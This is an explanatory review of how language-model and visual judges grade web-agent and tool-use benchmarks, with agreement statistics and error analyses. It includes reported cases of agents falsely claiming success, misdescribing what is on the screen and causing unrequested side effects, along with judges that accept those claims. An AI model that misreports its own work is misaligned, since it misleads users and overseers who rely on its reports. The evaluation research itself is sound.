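# Language-model and visual judges in agent, tool-use and web-page benchmarks: how reliable they are and how they err

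## How a model grades a benchmark, and how the grader is checked

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring the answers. Language-model benchmarks usually use an answer key, which gives one correct answer to each question, and a program checks whether the model's output matches it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from 2018 to 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. A language model did some of the grading in 17.1%, and people did some in 13.0%.

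Answer keys work poorly for benchmarks that ask a model to build a web page or that test agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps by clicking, typing or calling software tools. A request for a book review page has any number of acceptable results, and a shopping task may allow several routes and more than one product. Some benchmarks still use a rule-based check, a fixed program that decides success by comparing, say, the final state of a database or the text of the agent's answer with a stored value. Such a check takes little compute and always gives the same result, but its author has to foresee every form that success can take. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which collected expert labels for more than 1,300 agent runs, found that rules rejected many valid runs and so rated some agents lower than experts would have.

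Human graders can recognise a success that nobody foresaw, but they are slow. LMSYS, the group behind an early public ranking of chatbots, called human preference the gold standard but "notoriously slow and expensive to collect" in its post *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). The study behind that post, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), needed 58 people, mostly graduate students, to get about 3,000 votes on answers to 80 questions. Web pages take longer to grade than chat answers because the grader has to open them and try them out. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a platform where people vote on programs as they run, cites studies going back to 1990 in which readers misjudged code they had not run.

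A judge is a language model, with or without vision, that grades another system's output. It is fast and cheap and can give a written reason with each verdict, but these advantages don't show that it can replace human graders. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) objects that studies typically report an agreement figure between judge and humans and treat it as sufficient reason to stop using human graders. It proposes that the judge grade every item and people grade a subsample, whose results are then used to correct the judge's score.

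### One grading call

A grading call is a single request to the judge model that contains the task, evidence of what the tested system did, and grading instructions. The reply is text, and a program extracts a verdict from it.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes such a call in detail. The agents were tested on tau2-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and can change records in a database. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, received the trajectory (the record of an agent's observations, stated reasoning and actions on one task), which here included every message and tool call. To shorten the input, Im's code cut each tool result at 600 characters and kept only the beginning and end of any transcript over 12,000 characters. The judge saw neither the company's policy document nor a reference answer (a known correct answer, tool call or end state).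 It replied with pass or fail and a rationale. The code called the judge twice per run and counted a split verdict as a pass. Splits occurred in about 2% of runs, so this rule had little effect, but with a less consistent judge it would have raised every agent's success rate.

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave their judges the user's request, the web page's source code and, if the model could process images, a screenshot of the page as it first loaded. The instructions listed criteria for functionality, interface quality, code quality and interactivity, and the judge scored each criterion from 1 to 5. In another version, the judge marked specific requirements one by one, using a rubric arranged as a tree. Each leaf was a yes-or-no test, and the results added up to scores for intention, static quality and dynamic behaviour.

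The instructions can be quite plain. In their pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also tell it not to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names. The model must first explain its judgment, then end with one of three letters in a fixed format. Sometimes the reply does not fit the format, and the benchmark's code must retry, skip the item or assign a default. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats this fallback behaviour as one part of a judge's reliability that needs checking, alongside its accuracy.

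The judge can base its verdict only on what the call includes. If the code cuts the step where the agent cancelled the wrong booking, or the screenshot stops above a broken form, the judge cannot detect the fault.

### One output or two, still or running

Judges work in two formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one or calls a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one output on its own. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (six systems make 15 pairs, and 40 make 780). They also note that single-answer grading needs only one call per output, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes. Benchmark builders can also turn single scores into preferences by comparing them afterwards.

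A pairwise verdict ranks two outputs but doesn't show whether either is acceptable, so a broken page can win if the other page is broken too. Benchmarks therefore tend to grade tasks with a definite goal, such as changing a flight, one answer at a time as pass or fail. Pairwise comparison suits judgments of visual appeal.

A visual judge sees screenshots or video of the rendered output. A static judge sees only code, text or fixed screenshots, while an interactive judge gets its evidence by clicking, typing and scrolling in the running page. In Li and colleagues' interactive judge, a planner turns the request into test cases, an executor carries them out in the browser, and a summariser turns the results into a verdict. The executor was UI-TARS-1.5, a model for operating graphical interfaces. Arena, a company that runs public leaderboards of AI models, takes a related approach in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*,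 which uses computer-use agents to evaluate applications.

The mistakes a judge makes depend on the evidence it uses. A static judge may pass a button that does nothing because its code looks right. An interactive judge can click the button, but if its executor misses the click, the judge may report a working page as broken.

### MT-Bench and the first agreement figures

The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and was the first to test it systematically. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and both GPT-4 and human voters compared the answers in pairs.

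When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Random choice would have given 50% without ties and 33% with them. On 3,000 votes sampled from Chatbot Arena, the group's public voting site, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd on 87% of comparisons without ties and 64% with them.

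GPT-4 is long out of date, but people still quote the 85% figure. Leaving out ties removed roughly a third of the votes, presumably the hardest ones. The figure is also an average over pairings of six models of very different ability, including both GPT-4 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Agreement between GPT-4 and humans ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart. Someone comparing two agents of nearly equal skill should expect agreement closer to 70%.

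Zheng and colleagues also named three biases. Position bias is a preference for an output because of the order in which the judge sees it. Length bias, which they called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer output beyond what human raters show. Self-preference, which they called "self-enhancement bias", is a judge's excess preference for output from its own model or vendor. They had too little data to determine whether self-preference existed. A fourth bias, style bias, is a preference for a format or finish beyond what human raters show. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes list and emphasis formatting among the surface properties known to affect verdicts.

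The MT-Bench study countered position bias by calling the judge twice, with the answers in opposite order, and declaring a winner only if the same answer won both times. Otherwise the result was a tie. Li and colleagues later found, with web pages, that telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough.

The study also found that GPT-4 can misgrade answers to a question that it can solve correctly on its own. One question asked for the total price of some books, which was $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second assistant right. When asked the same question without seeing the assistants' answers, it got $280. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it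 to solve the problem first reduced that to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then showing it that solution as a reference answer, reduced it to 3.

### Agreement, chance and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to inflate. Suppose 100 agent runs, of which a human passes 10 and a judge also passes 10:

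| | Human passes | Human fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 5 | 5 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 runs, so the agreement rate is 90%. But two graders who each failed 90% of runs at random would both fail a run with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both pass it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance alone gives 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the graders cover:

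$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the agreement rate, 0.90, and $p_e$ for the rate that chance alone would give, 0.82. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that marked all 100 runs as failures without reading them would also reach 90% agreement, but its kappa would be 0. If both graders had each passed half the runs, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

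Precision and recall show which way the judge errs. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that humans also pass, here 5 of 10. Recall is the share of the humans' passes that the judge also passes, again 5 of 10. The judge passed five runs that humans failed (false positives) and failed five that humans passed (false negatives). These errors cancel, so the judge and the humans report the same success rate, 10%, although half of the judge's passes are wrong.

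One weakness of kappa is that it depends heavily on how often each verdict occurs. Im had two people label 120 tau2-bench runs. They agreed on 75.0% of runs about whether the agent had been right to change the database or leave it alone, and kappa was 0.477. They agreed on 74.2% about whether the agent had complied with company policy, but kappa was only 0.306. It was lower because both labellers answered "compliant" so often that they would have agreed on about 63% of runs by chance.

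Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report an extreme case from RewardBench, a collection of paired better and worse answers. The standard loading code always put the better answer first, so every human label was the same. Under that condition observed agreement equals chance agreement, and kappa was zero for every judge. After the researchers shuffled the order, the kappas were between 0.616 and 0.898. A kappa is hard to interpret without the pass rates, and comparing kappas across benchmarks is risky.

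Norman and colleagues also tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. They report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, cannot account for all of it, because 85% agreement with three equally likely outcomes would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the difference seems to come from items that humans called a tie, which they exclude from the agreement rate but apparently include in kappa. By the same calculation, the 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included gives a kappa of about 0.49, close to the reported 0.48.

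The best judge of early 2026 on this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a kappa of 0.511, about the same as GPT-4 in 2023. Disagreement among the voters probably limits the scores, since a judge can hardly agree with people much better than they agree with each other. Scores have risen far more on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness rather than taste. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a kappa of 0.309 there, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.875.

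Leaderboards often need only the right order of systems. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists rank correlation between systems among the usual checks on a judge, next to correlation with human ratings and agreement on pairs. The common version, Spearman's, ranks the systems once by judge and once by human, takes the difference $d$ between each system's two ranks, and computes

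$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ systems. If the judge swaps two neighbours in a list of five, the correlation is 0.9. But a judge that passes an extra 20 runs in every 100, for every agent, keeps the order intact and scores a perfect 1. Its leaderboard would be right and every success rate on it wrong.

### The same verdict and the right verdict

Repeatability is how often a judge returns the same verdict on the same item, and validity is whether that verdict is right. A judge that always chose the answer on the left would be perfectly repeatable but useless. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured a repeatability of 0.979 (1 is perfect) for the small model Qwen 3 8B, but its kappa against the correct labels, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.289. Running such a judge five times and taking the majority verdict would mostly return the same errors.

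Chen and colleagues also require a valid judge to keep its verdict after an irrelevant edit and change it after a relevant one, which repeat runs cannot test. They tested seven judges on deciding whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. An irrelevant edit might reorder clauses, while a relevant one might turn "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Human annotators confirmed which edits mattered. When set to a comparable level of steadiness, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. These figures may not carry over to agent runs, because judging scientific claims is a different task, but the same test can be applied there by planting a fault in an output that deserved to pass and checking whether the verdict changes.

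The human labels need scrutiny as well. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could therefore achieve much of its agreement with humans without assessing the content.

A judge that does well on one benchmark won't necessarily do well on another. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th and fifth. Some of this difference is noise, because the kappas on MT-Bench are so close that small differences move a judge several places. Even so, success at grading chat answers is weak evidence that a judge will grade agents and web pages well, since there it has to work from action logs, code and screenshots.

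## WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web: grading agents on live websites

Live websites change from week to week, so a benchmark that uses them can rarely store correct answers. The best-known benchmark of this kind is *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites such as Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. Only 22.3% of its tasks have a stable answer. The others involve things like finding a current flight price or summarizing reviews, so a person or a judge model has to check what the agent did.

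### WebVoyager's judge

The original judge was GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. It received the task, the agent's final answer and either the last few screenshots of the run or all of them, but not the list of the agent's actions. It then labelled the run a success or a failure.

The instructions also told the judge to go by the screenshots if they contradicted the answer, but to "choose to believe the content" if the answer contained something that no screenshot showed. The second rule protects an agent that read a fact on a page the judge never saw, but it also lets an agent pass by making things up.

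Hongliang He and colleagues checked the judge on 300 tasks, with three people grading each run. Before the graders discussed their differences, their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.7. When the judge saw only the last screenshot, it agreed with the graders' final verdict on 75.3% of runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. When it saw every screenshot, agreement rose to 85.3% and kappa to 0.70. The share of runs it marked successful also rose, from 47.7% to 58.3%, presumably because some of the proof was in earlier screenshots.

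On this evidence, the judge looked about as good as a human grader. But all the runs came from He and colleagues' agent, which could take at most 15 steps. Later agents made far longer runs.

### The 2025 audit

By early 2025, several developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) retested agents on a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They took many of the tasks from Mind2Web, an older crowdsourced collection, but had to discard many others because 47% of the 650 they sampled were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

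Online-Mind2Web tested six agents, starting each run on the relevant website and telling the agents not to use Google Search. At least two people labelled every trajectory from the task description, actions and screenshots, and a third settled any conflict. By these labels, Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent at the time, succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four were all close to 30%.

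### WebJudge's three steps

The audit also introduced a judge called WebJudge, which never sees the agent's final answer.

It starts by listing the task's key points. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating. The prompt forbids requirements that the task does not state, but in practice it makes one exception. If the task contains a word such as "cheapest" or "latest", the key point must be that the agent used the site's sorting function.

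Next, the model describes each screenshot and scores it from 1 to 5 on how much it shows of the steps or evidence needed for the task. The code keeps only screenshots that score 3 or more. This shortens the input while keeping relevant screenshots from the middle of the run.

Finally, the model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns success or failure. The rules for this step are strict. If the task asks for cars from 2004 to 2012 and the agent filters for 2001 to 2012, the run fails, even if the agent then picks a suitable car. A correct search that finds nothing counts as a success. Human graders with looser standards will disagree with WebJudge more often, regardless of which model runs it.

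Calling a model once per screenshot gets expensive when an agent takes a hundred steps, so Xue and colleagues trained WebJudge-7B, a small model based on the open Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to do the screenshot step. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini still lists the key points and gives the verdict, so the results for "the 7B model" come from both models together.

### Agreement and success rates

The audit compared WebJudge with WebVoyager's method and with an earlier one from Jiayi Pan and colleagues' *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024), in which the judge sees only the final screenshot. These are the average agreement rates with the human labels:

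| Method | With GPT-4o | With o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| Pan and colleagues (final screenshot) | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebVoyager (all screenshots and final answer) | 73.9% | 78.7% |

WebJudge-7B reached 87.0%. WebVoyager's averages cover five agents, because the sixth, SeeAct, gives no final answer.

These rates look less impressive when compared with a judge that marks every run as a failure without reading it. On runs by Browser Use, an open-source agent, such a judge would have reached 70% agreement, while WebVoyager's method with GPT-4o reached 71.3%.

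The success rates show which way the judges erred:

| Agent | Human labels | WebJudge, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

GPT-4o scored every agent too high, by 7.8 points on average, and o4-mini scored every agent too low, by 3.8 points. Their scores for Operator were 13.5 points apart, although their agreement rates with humans on that agent differed by only about two points.

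The published figures are enough to work out both kinds of error. With GPT-4o, the judge disagreed with humans on 18.2% of Operator's runs and overstated its success rate by 10.5 points. If $x$ is the share of all runs that the judge wrongly passed and $y$ the share that it wrongly failed, then

$$x + y = 18.2, \qquad x - y = 10.5,$$

which gives $x \approx 14.4$ and $y \approx 3.9$. Humans failed 38.7% of the runs, so the judge passed about 37% of the failures. The same sums for o4-mini give $x \approx 6.7$ and $y \approx 9.7$, so it passed about 17% of the failures. Its success rate for Operator was off by only 3 points partly because its errors cancelled.

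Both versions put Operator first and Claude Computer Use 3.7 second, as humans did. They disagreed about the order of the other four, but this means little because the human labels put those agents within 2.7 points of each other, and with 300 tasks the standard error of each score is about that large.

### False claims and lost evidence

Xue and colleagues attribute the poor performance of WebVoyager's grading method mainly to false claims in the agents' final messages. When asked to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use answered with a list of cars that were in Wisconsin and California. In another run, it described job listings as the most recent without having sorted them by date. A judge instructed to accept claims about anything not shown in the screenshots could easily pass the second answer.

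WebJudge avoids this by ignoring the final message, so it cannot detect when an agent reaches the right page but reports the wrong number.

The other cause is that judges can miss evidence in long trajectories. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots. Pan and colleagues' method shows the judge only the last one, so it may miss a filter that the agent set wrongly much earlier. With GPT-4o, the method's agreement fell from 84.7% on SeeAct to 71.7% on Operator. In WebVoyager's method, the judge must find the few useful screenshots among dozens of useless ones. As Operator's runs grew longer, agreement fell sharply for both methods but stayed fairly high for WebJudge, even at 80 steps.

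The comparison can't show how much each cause contributed, because the methods differ in several inputs at once. Running WebVoyager's judge without the final answer would have helped separate the causes.

### Easy tasks and uneven grading

Bad judging explains only part of the gap between 90% on WebVoyager and 30% or 60% on Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that only typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, and people graded those runs, so a lenient automatic judge cannot explain that score. On a sample of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks it solved 22%, and only about 3% of the hard ones.

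Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, had two people review all 643 original tasks. About 15% barely needed a browser, such as one asking for the men's 100-metre world record. More than 75 contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. Developers decided for themselves how to handle such problems. Some dropped tasks, and Skyvern, a browser-agent company, changed a task that asked for a five-star cookie recipe so that it asked for at least 4.5 stars.

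Developers also graded their agents in different ways. Google's Project Mariner team used three human graders per task, while Skyvern used only a judge. Browser Use reported 89% after a judge graded the runs and humans reviewed only those it had failed or left undecided. Such a review can only raise the score. If a judge wrongly passes 10 runs in 100 and wrongly fails another 10, its overall success rate is correct, but correcting only the false failures makes the score 10 points too high.

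Akkil and colleagues released a revised set of 535 tasks with named websites, updated dates and written success criteria. Their two graders agreed on 95.9% of verdicts. Operator succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original tasks. The 18-point drop does not measure judge error, because the tasks and the grading changed together and OpenAI's grading method is unknown. Akkil and colleagues recommend human grading until someone validates an automatic judge more rigorously.

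### Human checks on the official leaderboard

OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group behind Online-Mind2Web, keeps separate leaderboards for human grading and WebJudge grading. Its rules, which reflect the audit, require that agents start on the specified website, that WebJudge run on o4-mini, and that the action history leave out the agent's final answer and any other text the agent wrote.

The group has outsourced the human grading to Careerflow. Kohli (2026), in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*, writes that more than one reviewer judges each trajectory independently, followed by a quality check and a final review. According to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, a submission now needs both a WebJudge score and this human review, which costs $3,500 for all 300 runs. Careerflow, which sells the human review, also says WebJudge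 is "6 to 10% off" the true success rate, but does not explain the figure. The audit found a smaller error of 3.8 points.

Some evidence suggests that WebJudge's error has changed direction. Steel.dev's *online mind2web*, an unofficial tracker, lists results from the agent company Yutori in which Claude 4.5 scored 55.0% by human grading and 59.3% by WebJudge. If Yutori used o4-mini as the judge model, as the rules require, WebJudge scored this agent too high after scoring all six agents in 2025 too low. A fixed correction to WebJudge's scores would then be unreliable.

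In November 2026 the leading human-graded scores were 97.67% for Hark Handoff and 97.3% for Yutori's Navigator n1.5, a difference of one task in 300. When agents succeed this often, almost all of a judge's mistakes are successful runs marked as failures. The audit's figures imply that WebJudge with o4-mini failed about 16% of Operator's successful runs. At that rate, an agent that truly succeeds 97% of the time would score about 82%. Comparisons with older scores also need care because, according to the *Online Mind2Web* dataset page, outdated tasks will be replaced regularly, with an update in January 2026.

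### Verifiers and their false-positive rates

Researchers who work on computer-use agents often call their judges verifiers, and they still commonly report how often a verifier agrees with people. *ANCHOR* (2026), for example, reports that its verifier agreed with people on 87 of 100 desktop runs. But developers also use verifiers to select training data, and the false-positive rate matters more for that purpose. This is the share of failed runs that the verifier passes, and training on those runs teaches the agent bad habits.

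Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured it for the older judges and for their own Universal Verifier. Theirs writes a rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run, so that the agent's behaviour cannot shape the criteria. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion separately, and makes a further pass to look for side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart. Outside annotators labelled 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent:

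| Judge | Model | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with humans on 64% of these runs, compared with 85.7% in the audit. The new agent, the new annotators or their new guidelines could account for the drop. Both older judges were stricter when run on a newer model, but they still passed more than a quarter of the failed runs.

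Even passing 8% of failed runs matters when an agent rarely succeeds. The error rates imply that people passed only about 18 of the 106 runs. The Universal Verifier would then have passed about 12 of those successes and 7 of the 88 failures, so more than a third of its passes were wrong. For WebJudge with o4-mini, the share was about two thirds. The Universal Verifier's 31% rate of missed successes is based on only five or six runs.

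The Universal Verifier's false-positive rate was 1% on a second set of 140 runs, but its developers had used that set to refine it, so the 8% is the fairer estimate. When the outside annotators saw the verifier's reasoning after grading on their own, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. They may have missed real faults at first or deferred to a confident explanation, and the study's design makes it impossible to determine which.

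Rosset and colleagues also regraded existing WebVoyager runs with the Universal Verifier, so only the judge changed. The success rate of an agent built on GPT-5 fell from 90.6% under the benchmark's own judge to 71.0%, and Fara-7B's fell from 74.6% to 37.9%. The true rates are probably in between, since the Universal Verifier missed about a third of successes in both labelled sets. But those misses are too few to explain Fara-7B's drop, so WebVoyager's judge must have passed many failed runs.

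All these judges work from a recording, but *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier inspect the machine after the agent has stopped. For instance, a screenshot may show edited text in a document, and the verifier can check the file on disk to see whether the agent saved it. The verifier also checks the agent's own report of success, and it can abstain when the evidence is inconclusive.

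VeriCUA wrongly passed fewer failed runs than either a visual judge that makes one call or check programs that a model writes for each task, with all three running on Gemini 3 Flash. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the visual judge passed 15.4% of failed runs, the generated checks 16.9% and VeriCUA 7.7%. On OSWorld, which has desktop tasks, the rates were 27.9%, 25.9% and 13.9%. On ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software, they were 24.8%, 21.7% and 5.4%. Some of this improvement comes from abstentions, because VeriCUA abstained on 18% to 30% of runs and the comparison counts each abstention as a verdict that the run failed. Even so, its recall, the share of successful runs it passed, was higher than the visual judge's on AndroidWorld, the same on ScienceBoard and only about four points lower on OSWorld.

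The reference labels in this comparison come from the benchmarks' own scripts, which are sometimes wrong. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators checked the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no false passes, but each found more than 30 successful runs that the scripts had marked as failures. When a verifier correctly passes such a run, it is counted as a false positive, so VeriCUA's 13.9% on OSWorld may be too high.

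## AgentRewardBench: judges and fixed rules err in opposite directions

Benchmark builders who control the websites can write a rule-based check for each task instead of using a judge. *AgentRewardBench* compared judges and rule-based checks with human experts on the same agent runs. Its 1,302 runs come from five benchmarks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use self-hosted sites such as a shop and a forum, WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++ use the business software ServiceNow, and AssistantBench uses the open web. The agents ran on four models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL.

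Six experts on web agents judged whether the agent in the runs achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. A second expert relabelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, and the two labels for success agreed on 89.3% of them. Agreement on the other agents and benchmarks is unknown.

The study tested 12 judges. Three followed earlier designs, and two of those were versions of Pan and colleagues' judge. The other nine used a simpler design, in which one model received the goal, the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and the final page. The page was either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, the text outline that browsers build for screen readers.

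### False passes and missed successes

The most precise judge, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. The benchmarks' own rules had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall, so they missed 44% of the successful runs.

A fixed rule can fail a correct answer. In one WebArena task, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It replied in a full sentence that the park closest to Portland was Acadia National Park. The run failed because the rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park". A rule that accepted any answer containing the name would have passed this run, but it would also pass an answer that listed Acadia among several guesses.

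Precision $P$ and recall $R$ together determine how far a grader's success rate is from the true one. If the agents truly succeed on $S$ runs, the grader correctly passes $R \times S$ of them. Those runs make up a share $P$ of all its passes, so it passes $RS/P$ runs in total, and

$$\frac{\text{reported success rate}}{\text{true success rate}} = \frac{R}{P}.$$

This ratio is 0.831/0.698, or about 1.19, for the GPT-4o judge and 0.559/0.838, or about 0.67, for the rules. On average, then, an agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks would score about 36% with the judge and 20% with the rules.

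Results on individual benchmarks differ from these averages. On WorkArena, where the tasks are basic, the rules passed no failed runs and missed only 8% of successes. On WorkArena++, the GPT-4o judge's recall fell to 55.8%, and it scored two of the four agents too low.

The errors also affect some agents more than others, so the choice of grader can change their order. These are the success rates of two agents:

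| Benchmark | Grader | GPT-4o agent | Qwen2.5-VL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | Experts | 35.9% | 21.7% |
| | GPT-4o judge | 47.8% | 34.8% |
| | Rules | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| WebArena | Experts | 42.3% | 33.3% |
| | GPT-4o judge | 50.0% | 52.6% |
| | Rules | 25.6% | 29.5% |
| WorkArena++ | Experts | 18.4% | 13.8% |
| | GPT-4o judge | 11.5% | 14.9% |
| | Rules | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| All five | Experts | 31.3% | 22.3% |
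| | GPT-4o judge | 35.3% | 31.7% |
| | Rules | 16.3% | 19.5% |

Experts scored GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL on all three benchmarks shown separately. Under the rules, Qwen2.5-VL led on two and tied on the third. The judge also scored Qwen2.5-VL higher on WebArena and WorkArena++, though by only two runs on WebArena. Over all five benchmarks, GPT-4o led by 9 points according to the experts and by less than 4 according to the judge, but it trailed under the rules. All the graders assessed the same runs, so these differences come entirely from the grading.

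### Judges that believe the agent

The researchers examined runs that GPT-4o had misjudged and described four kinds of error, though they did not count how often each occurred.

Sometimes the agent misreads the screen and the judge accepts its description. In one task, the user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened the second item in the first row, but wrote that the layout showed it was the right one. The judge had no screenshot to check this against and marked the run as successful.

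An agent may also falsely claim success. On a WorkArena++ task, one agent tried several times to filter a list by a unique ID. Every attempt failed, but the agent wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its reasoning.

The judge can also miss a detail of the task. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found Cocoa Puffs, added them to the cart and stopped without buying them, but the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

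Finally, the judge can misunderstand an action. A user wanted the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent had the answer on its screen but ended the run by reporting that the task was impossible. The judge noticed that the time was visible and passed the run, even though the user never got the answer.

More data about the page did not solve the problem. The researchers varied what GPT-4o mini saw of the final page:

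| Page data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

Adding the tree to the screenshot lowered precision by 2.4 points, and the researchers suggest that the extra information distracted the judge. The difference is small and comes from one weak model. Without the screenshot or the tree, the judge had only the web addresses, the actions and the agent's reasoning, yet its precision was within four points of the best result. It apparently relied mostly on the agent's own account even when it was also given the page.

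However, hiding the agent's reasoning does not necessarily make a judge more accurate. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this on phone agents in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Given three screenshots from each run, GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 87.3% of runs. Adding the agent's reasoning raised this to 88.9%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 84.0% with or without it. With up to 48 smaller screenshots and no reasoning, GPT-5-mini reached 90.8%. The reasoning seems to help when the judge has few screenshots, and more screenshots can replace it. But these are agreement rates, which could hide an increase in false passes.

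### Side effects

An agent can complete a task and still cause harmful side effects, such as buying several products the user never asked for. The judges in *AgentRewardBench* were very poor at detecting these. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree flagged 91.7% of the runs where experts saw possible side effects, but only 7.7% of its flags were correct.

The published recall figures imply that experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 runs used for testing, or 6.5%. GPT-4o flagged roughly three quarters of all runs, and its precision was only about one percentage point higher than the 6.5% a judge would get by flagging every run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more selective, but its precision was only about 14%, and it missed more than half of the runs with side effects. Repetition was much easier to judge, probably because repeated actions are easy to see in the action list. GPT-4o found 96.9%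 of the runs in which the agent kept repeating actions, with 80.4% precision.

### WebJudge's precision and its cost in recall

Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge on the same trajectories. WebJudge does not use the agent's reasoning or final answer, which removes the source of two of the four errors. Precision rose to 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini, close to that of the fixed rules.

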